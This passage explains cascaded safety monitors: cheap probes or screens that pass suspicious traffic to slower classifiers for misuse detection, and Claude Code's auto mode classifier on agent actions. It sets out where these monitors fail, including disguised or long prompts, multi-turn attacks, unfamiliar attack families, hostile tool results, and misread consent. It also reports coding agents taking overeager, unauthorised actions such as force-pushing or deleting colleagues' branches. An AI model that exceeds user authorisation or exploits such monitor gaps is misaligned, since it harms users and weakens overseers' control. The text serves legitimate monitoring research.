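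The researchers count the third choice as correct. It was the safest of the three, but running the same cases again would add little because the agent had already reproduced the bug. The third verifier's written summary suggested that the program might already be working. A reader could spot that mistake by comparing the summary with the agent's earlier test, but could not have spotted it from a single score.

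## Cheap screens that pass suspicious traffic to a slower classifier

AI companies check conversations with their models for misuse, such as requests for help with making biological weapons. Nearly all conversations are harmless, but running a second language model on every one to find the exceptions takes a lot of compute. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each built a cascade in which a screen that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes only some of them to a slower classifier.

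These cascades test the routing half of the hybrid design but not the decomposed verification, because the slower classifier classifies an exchange (a user's prompt and the model's response) as a whole, without splitting it into claims or steps. The check can stop a response before the user has seen all of it, but it usually records only a score.

### Reading the model's own activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

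p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

A probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. Reading all of them takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

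The probe has to judge a response while the model is still writing it, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless question and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless and still learn from what follows. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm.

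A probe's score is hard to explain because it depends on thousands of activations at once. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a monitor that instead uses logical rules a person can read. The monitor reached 95.5% accuracy, but the best probe was more accurate.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models trained on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, based on a written set of rules called a constitution. The version that Anthropic described in 2025 added 23% to the compute needed to run the main model, and refused 0.38% of real traffic. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe:

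1. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its response.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which is a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses to continue if the result is too high.

The probe can't refuse anything by itself, so its false alarms use extra compute but don't directly block users. Anthropic can therefore make it oversensitive.

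Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others. The table gives compute relative to the oldest system.

| System | Compute | Real traffic refused | Serious failures that testers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
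| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe cascade used about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, and an eighth of the compute of the cascade without a probe. The formula from earlier accounts for the eightfold saving. In the cascade without a probe, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier used most of it. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total down to about 0.055.

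Routing accounts for only part of the fortyfold reduction in compute. Newer models and more efficient software had already cut the exchange classifier's compute to about a third.

Cunningham and colleagues also report a hundredfold reduction in compute on a fixed set of test exchanges, but against a different baseline, the Haiku-based classifier running on every exchange. A cascade of the probe and that classifier also caught more attacks than the baseline. Since the classifier uses nearly all of the compute, the hundredfold reduction implies that the probe escalated about 1% of the test exchanges. On real traffic it escalated 5.5%, so the reduction against the same baseline would be about 18-fold.

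How low the refusal rate looks also depends on the comparison. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in what Anthropic calls a shadow deployment, which normally means a system scores real traffic without blocking it. This rate is far below the 0.38% from 2025, but it is only slightly below the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the oldest system in their table, and the two systems in between refused even less.

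The probe would escalate about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges, and the system would refuse about 50. Nobody reports how many of those 50 would be dangerous, but since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%.

The detection figures come from people who tried to get around the safeguards by finding a single approach that would extract detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An approach counted as a serious failure of the safeguards if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. After about 1,700 hours, nobody had found an approach that worked on all eight questions against the probe cascade.

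The probe cascade had one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. At the failure rate of the cascade without a probe, that many attempts would have produced one or two, so the result doesn't show that the probe cascade is more robust. The evidence does suggest that compute fell eightfold without an obvious loss of detection. However, expert testers outside the main programme found approaches that worked broadly against the cascade without a probe, after a lot of effort and with automated tools.

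### Why two kinds of detector work better together

A second model often repeats the first model's mistakes, as the earlier experiments with language-model judges showed. Probes seem to be a partial exception. Cunningham and colleagues scored the same attack attempts with a probe and two separate classifiers, one based on Haiku and one smaller. The probe's scores matched the Haiku-based classifier's less closely than the smaller classifier's did, even though all three detectors had learned from similar data. Pairing the Haiku-based classifier with the probe also caught more attacks than pairing it with the smaller classifier, and used less compute.

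A plausible reason is that the detectors use different evidence. A separate classifier has to interpret the text on its own, whereas the probe reads the activations of the model writing the response. That larger model may correctly interpret a passage that a small classifier misinterprets. Cunningham and colleagues measured the difference between the detectors' scores but didn't establish its cause.

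For escalated exchanges, the final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where each z is a raw score before conversion to a probability. Suppose the system refuses whenever z is above 0. If a harmful exchange scores 3 from the probe and −1 from the classifier, the total is 1.2 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have let it through. If a harmless chemistry question scores 1 from the probe and −4 from the classifier, the total is −1.25 and the user gets an answer. Corrections of this second kind are useful because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

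The classifier can't correct the probe when the probe scores a harmful exchange too low to escalate. The two detectors' different strengths therefore help only if the probe gives the exchange at least a slightly elevated score.

### Two thresholds for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind cascade that checks only the user's prompt, looking for requests for help with cyberattacks. Like the scientific fact-checker described earlier, the cascade has two thresholds, so its probe, unlike Anthropic's, can either clear or flag a prompt on its own. A language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only the prompts that score between the thresholds.

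Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by minimizing a weighted average of errors on one set of prompts, then tested the cascade on another. They weighted false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare and a false alarm affects a legitimate user. On the test prompts, the weighted error was 2.04% for Flash alone and 2.64% for their selected probe alone, which cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

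The cascade achieved a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also report a low error when the probe escalated 8% of prompts. Escalating 8% of prompts would normally cost about a twelfth as much as escalating all of them, so the 8% and the one-fiftieth presumably describe different settings. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the experiment is better evidence that the cascade matches Flash than that it beats Flash.

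Past a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model, Flash, made the results worse. Flash is accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity, compared with 6.7% for the probe. If the probe is already right, a second classification can only introduce an error, as when a model rechecks a correct answer.

Google DeepMind has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini products.

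### Screening by topic

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-tier screen that covers all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to outside tools and final outputs. A fast classifier checks whether the content is about biology, rather than whether it looks harmful. If it is about biology, a reasoning model decides which category of biological risk it belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it.

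The screen only has to recognise the subject, which is easier than telling a vaccine researcher from someone planning an attack. But it escalates a great deal of harmless biology, which makes the second tier more expensive to run. OpenAI doesn't report what share of traffic the screen escalates or what the system costs, so its efficiency can't be compared with that of the other two cascades.

| Tier | What it has to recognise | Catch rate | Share of its flags that are right |
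|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Content about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biological content | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The product of the two catch rates, 80%, isn't a fair estimate for the whole system. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on a sample meant to resemble real traffic, but tested the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including some that an earlier version had missed. The monitor should do better on ordinary cases. The topic classifier's 96% is its catch rate for all biology, and its rate for the small dangerous part could be higher or lower.

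OpenAI reused both models for GPT-5 without retesting them individually, but outside testers attacked the complete system. In one campaign, OpenAI reviewed 60 examples of attacks that had apparently worked on GPT-5 itself. The monitor would have blocked 58 of them, and the other two turned out not to be harmful. The UK government's AI Security Institute found one attack that got past every layer.

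The monitor leaves a better record than a probe does because it writes out its reasoning before assigning each response to a named category of risk. OpenAI gave the UK institute access to this reasoning during testing. A reviewer could use it to see why the monitor blocked a response, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its verdict. Content that the topic classifier lets through has no such explanation.

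OpenAI checks more broadly for misbehaviour by the model itself. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer monitor that reads the model's chain of thought and actions. OpenAI runs this monitor on all of the model's tool use and says that doing so has a "significant compute cost".

### What the screen discards

A slower checker can't recover anything the screen has discarded, so a weak screen can miss many cases even if the checker is excellent.

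In *WebOverlay*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss at Google. They wanted to find web pages where a cookie notice or other pop-up covers the content. They had already distilled Gemini 2.5 Flash into a small image model that costs $63 per million pages, and they tried to save more by putting an older, cheaper detector in front of it.

| Pages sent to the distilled model | Pages with pop-ups that got through the screen |
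|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 74.7% | 86.4% |
| 46.7% | 69.0% |
| 36.4% | 60.2% |

The screen passed slightly less than half of the pages to the distilled model and missed almost a third of the pop-ups. The distilled model finds about 87% of the pop-ups in the pages it receives. If its misses were independent of the screen's, the two together would find about 60% of all pop-ups (0.69 × 0.87). On a million pages like those in the test, the screen would save about $34 and discard about 55,000 pages with pop-ups.

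Another candidate for the screen was even less useful. Nearly all of its scores were close to 0.5, so any threshold either sent on most pages or discarded many of the pop-ups. Huang and colleagues call the cascade a negative result and recommend running the distilled model on every page, except perhaps when traffic is too heavy.

Screening is harder here than in misuse detection because 18% of the pages had pop-ups, and even a perfect screen would have to send all of those to the slower classifier. Dangerous requests are so rare that a good misuse screen can avoid forwarding most traffic and still catch nearly all the dangerous requests.

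A screen can also do well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes without very long prompts, then tested them on prompts often hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The table shows the share of harmful requests each detector missed.

| Test | Probe that averages over the prompt | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
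| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations with several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests that another model had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe failed on long prompts because a few suspicious tokens hardly change an average over so many others. The selected probe scores stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't lower the score. But a longer prompt also has more stretches that could trigger a false alarm, and one probe that relied on the highest scores flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

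The selected probe still missed twice as many disguised requests as Flash did. If the probe gives a disguised request a very low score, the cascade accepts it without sending it to Flash. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested unfamiliar cases more systematically. They studied systems that look for attacks in website requests, where a fast model selects requests for a slower model or a person to examine. They left one family of attacks at a time out of the training data, including path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files that aren't meant to be public.

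They used Jev, the cheap judge that returns only probabilities, as the fast model. They then tried to save money by adding an even cheaper first stage that passed the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev. In every case, the system could escalate about 5% of harmless traffic for closer examination.

| First stage | Path traversal attacks that the system escalated |
|---|---|
| A model that looks at short sequences of characters | 19% |
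| ModernBERT, a small language model | 79% |
| A fixed set of security rules | 97% |
| None, so Jev reads everything | 99% |

The character model did no better than chance, since a random 20% of traffic would have included about 20% of the attacks. Jev would have detected nearly all of the remaining attacks, but the character model did not pass them on.

The attacks weren't inherently hard to detect. The character model used alone escalated 97% of them when path traversal was in the training data, but only 2% when it wasn't. ModernBERT's rate fell from almost 100% to 55%. Across ten training runs, ModernBERT confidently misclassified between 37% and 60% of the unfamiliar attacks, giving them less than a 5% chance of being attacks. A system that escalated only uncertain cases would have let these through.

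Jev's 99% may be too favourable, because its developer hasn't disclosed its training data, which could include these publicly known attacks. Jev did escalate all nine of the study's attacks that became public after Jev's release, but it also escalated 37% of harmless requests that were formatted like attacks.

The fixed rules look like the best compromise in the table, since nobody trained them on particular attack families. They would cut Jev's cost for a website with ten million requests a day from about $93,000 a year to less than $20,000. With the rules screening traffic first, the system escalated at least 89% of every family that Kisielewicz and colleagues left out of training.

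The rules did much worse on attacks based on software flaws from 2025 and 2026. The system escalated 73% of these when the rules screened traffic first, compared with 98% when Jev checked everything. With the rules, it escalated only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because many of these look like ordinary website use. The rules gave 80% of them a score of zero, the same as most harmless traffic, so lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would have sent nearly everything to Jev.

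## Claude Code's auto mode: a two-stage check on an agent's actions

A misuse cascade checks what people ask a model and what the model writes. A coding agent can also do damage by running commands, so Anthropic built a cascade called auto mode to check the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode replaces most of the permission requests that Claude Code would otherwise send users. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

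### Approval fatigue

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

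A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Stronger evidence is that users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission requests turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 80 in which users had let the agent approve its own actions. Requests that gave users too little information contributed to 31 reports. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script does.

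*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may also reflect pressure to finish the work, so developers shouldn't take it as a sign of trust. People who approve fewer actions themselves may still be watching the agent. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

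### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a program, and some exist only on the user's computer while others are on a server that colleagues share. The task might go like this, with an ending adapted from Anthropic's log of real incidents:

1. The agent searches the project for mentions of old branches. A search can't change anything, so it runs without a check.
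2. The agent edits a project file that lists the branches. This also skips the check, because users can review edits inside the project through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. The agent proposes a shell command that would delete every matching branch on the shared server. Most shell commands go to a classifier, which is another Claude model.
4. The classifier first acts as a fast filter. It reads the request and the command, and outputs a single token that means "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking, and it flags this command.
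5. The same model then reviews the same input, but writes out its reasoning before it decides. It compares the command with a list of forbidden kinds of action, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. The request was vague and the deletion is irreversible, so it blocks the command.
6. The agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, such as deleting only the branches on the user's computer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

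Users can also write rules that allow particular commands without a check. Auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code.

Of the harmless actions that reach the filter, only about one in 12 goes on to the written review. The review also takes less computation than processing the input from scratch, because only the last instruction changes and the system can reuse nearly all of the filter's work on the input.

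In the hybrid design's terms, the screen selects actions by type and then by apparent risk, and the check happens before the action. But the slower review follows several steps within one call instead of decomposing the action into separate judgements.

### Why the checker doesn't read the agent's explanation

In the March design, the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as the deletion command. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes because it might lead the classifier to a bad decision. For example, the agent could write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, or that the branches were its own. Such a claim could be false even if the agent isn't trying to deceive the classifier.

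Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. A probe scans those results separately before the agent reads them.

In Anthropic's tests, giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at judging overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Withholding the user's messages too produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

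If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the missing information leaves the classifier unable to tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some context that doesn't depend on the agent's account. The classifier now receives the project's standing instructions and, before some destructive commands, information on whether the user has unsaved work in version control.

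A similar problem arises when one agent delegates a task to another. The second agent receives the instruction as if it came from a user, so everything it does looks authorised. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks the instruction at the handover, when it can still compare the instruction with what the real user said.

The agent's explanations are hidden from the classifier, but a separate monitor could still read the agent's chain of thought for signs of bad intent. If the agent concealed its reasons, the classifier could still catch a harmful action.

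### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| System | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then written review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

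The written review clears most of the filter's false alarms:

1 − 0.4/8.5 ≈ 95%

But it also releases some of the overeager actions that the filter had caught:

1 − 83/93.4 ≈ 11%

For synthetic leaks, the same calculation gives 4%. Of every 100 overeager actions, the review misses about 10 and the filter about 7.

Whether the review is worth adding depends on how rare dangerous actions are, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 checked actions are dangerous. The filter alone would block about 93 of them and 8,490 harmless actions. With the review, the system would block 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones, so about one block in six would be correct. The review would avoid about 780 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it let through. A false block usually leads to only one retry, since the agent can look for another way. If the dangerous action might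 destroy a company's database, 780 retries could be better than letting it through.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from 52 actions, of which the system missed about nine. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, and the 11% release rate depends on five or six actions. Anthropic also tuned the filter on the same set, so the filter's 6.6% may be optimistic. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to spot.

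### Recognising danger but misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, even though the user never mentioned overwriting anything. The classifier could also treat approval of one earlier action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

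A decomposed checker could use separate calls to determine what an action does and whether it was authorised. In the branch example, one call might report that the command deletes 14 branches from the shared server, nine of them created by colleagues. Another call would receive that report and the user's messages, and have to quote the words that permit each effect. The user asked to "clean up old branches" without mentioning colleagues' work, so the missing permission would be hard to overlook.

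It might not work, though, because the written review already covers the rules before the user's intent, and this mistake still occurs. A stricter test of consent could also block more actions that users want. Anthropic's figures don't compare one call with two on the same actions, so they don't show whether two would work better.

Better evidence supports finding out what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows a model what changed, and then keeps the changes or rolls them back. The researchers tested it on 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one the program that the command ran also destroyed a file.

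| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus its own earlier prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effect prevented harm but did not reduce false alarms. A separate call that guesses what a command does may therefore help less than a record of what the command did. These tasks don't test the consent question, because the user never asked for the damage.

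Wu and colleagues found that 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 6.9% with Caper instead. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 10.0%. But they ran auto mode with another company's agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used Anthropic's models to test whether auto mode blocks actions the user hasn't authorised. They wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking the agent to deal with "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system with similar jobs that the user hadn't authorised it to touch. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of them. Some of those allowed were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier by design. Of the actions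 the classifier checked, it allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The classifier seemed to react more to how many things a command affected than to whether the user had authorised each one. The mix of tasks partly explains this pattern. Another plausible reason is that Anthropic removes tool results, which the classifier would often need to tell whose job a command cancels. A separate call to check consent would lack the same information unless it came from a trustworthy source.

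The tests date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since made the rule on consent more explicit. Under its configuration guide, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does. Some actions, including sending private data outside, stay blocked in auto mode even if the user asks for them. The August announcement doesn't include a new miss rate for real overeager actions, so it is unclear how much these changes helped.

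### Auto mode compared with human approval

For its August comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and in each session Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no harmful effect. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

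| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits approval fatigue. The overlap between what the testers and auto mode caught suggests that a tired reviewer would add little to auto mode. If either could block a command, together they would catch 89.6%.

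The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in this experiment, so only their catch rates can be compared. The planted commands also probably did little to test auto mode's weakest point, because a command swapped in at random is unlikely to resemble something the user asked for.

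Independent studies have found much higher human catch rates in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. In another group, a model handled some of the harmless actions and passed all seven to the participants, who still approved them 46% of the time. Many of these actions were arguably helpful, so approving them wasn't always careless.

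*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 80 people. Reviewers shown a conventional permission request approved 55% of unsafe actions. When the request also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. Organising the same facts around the action's consequences reduced this to 24.2%, though this further drop could be due to chance.

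People in both of these studies often saw unsafe actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one per session. Real danger is rare, so Anthropic's set-up is more realistic in that respect. But its 13.6% figure comes from people who click through ordinary requests, and better requests might raise it considerably. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

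Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, the share with serious harm would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm.

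An outside company, Apollo Research, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more information about the project, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use. Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these comparisons, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

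### The record it leaves

Most actions leave very little explanation. The percentages below are shares of the harmless actions in Anthropic's March test.

| Outcome | Share | What the classifier produces |
|---|---|---|
| Filter allows the action | 91.5% | One token |
| Review allows the action | 8.1% | Written reasoning |
| Review blocks the action | 0.4% | Written reasoning |

Searches and edits inside the project that skip the classifier have no verdict at all, although version control may show what an edit changed.

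Users get less explanation than the table suggests. Claude Code keeps a list of blocked actions, where a user can read the command and allow the agent to try again. In most sessions, however, the stated reason is now only the name of the rule that the action broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user can look up the rule, but can't tell from its name why the classifier applied it or why it didn't count the user's request as permission.

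The record is weakest for dangerous actions that go ahead, because they never appear on the list of blocked actions. At the March rates, about 17 of every 100 overeager actions would get through. About ten of them would come with written reasoning from the review, and Anthropic presumably discovered the problem with consent by reading reasoning of this kind. The other seven would have only the filter's single token, which doesn't show whether the classifier failed to detect the danger or treated the action as one the user had agreed to.
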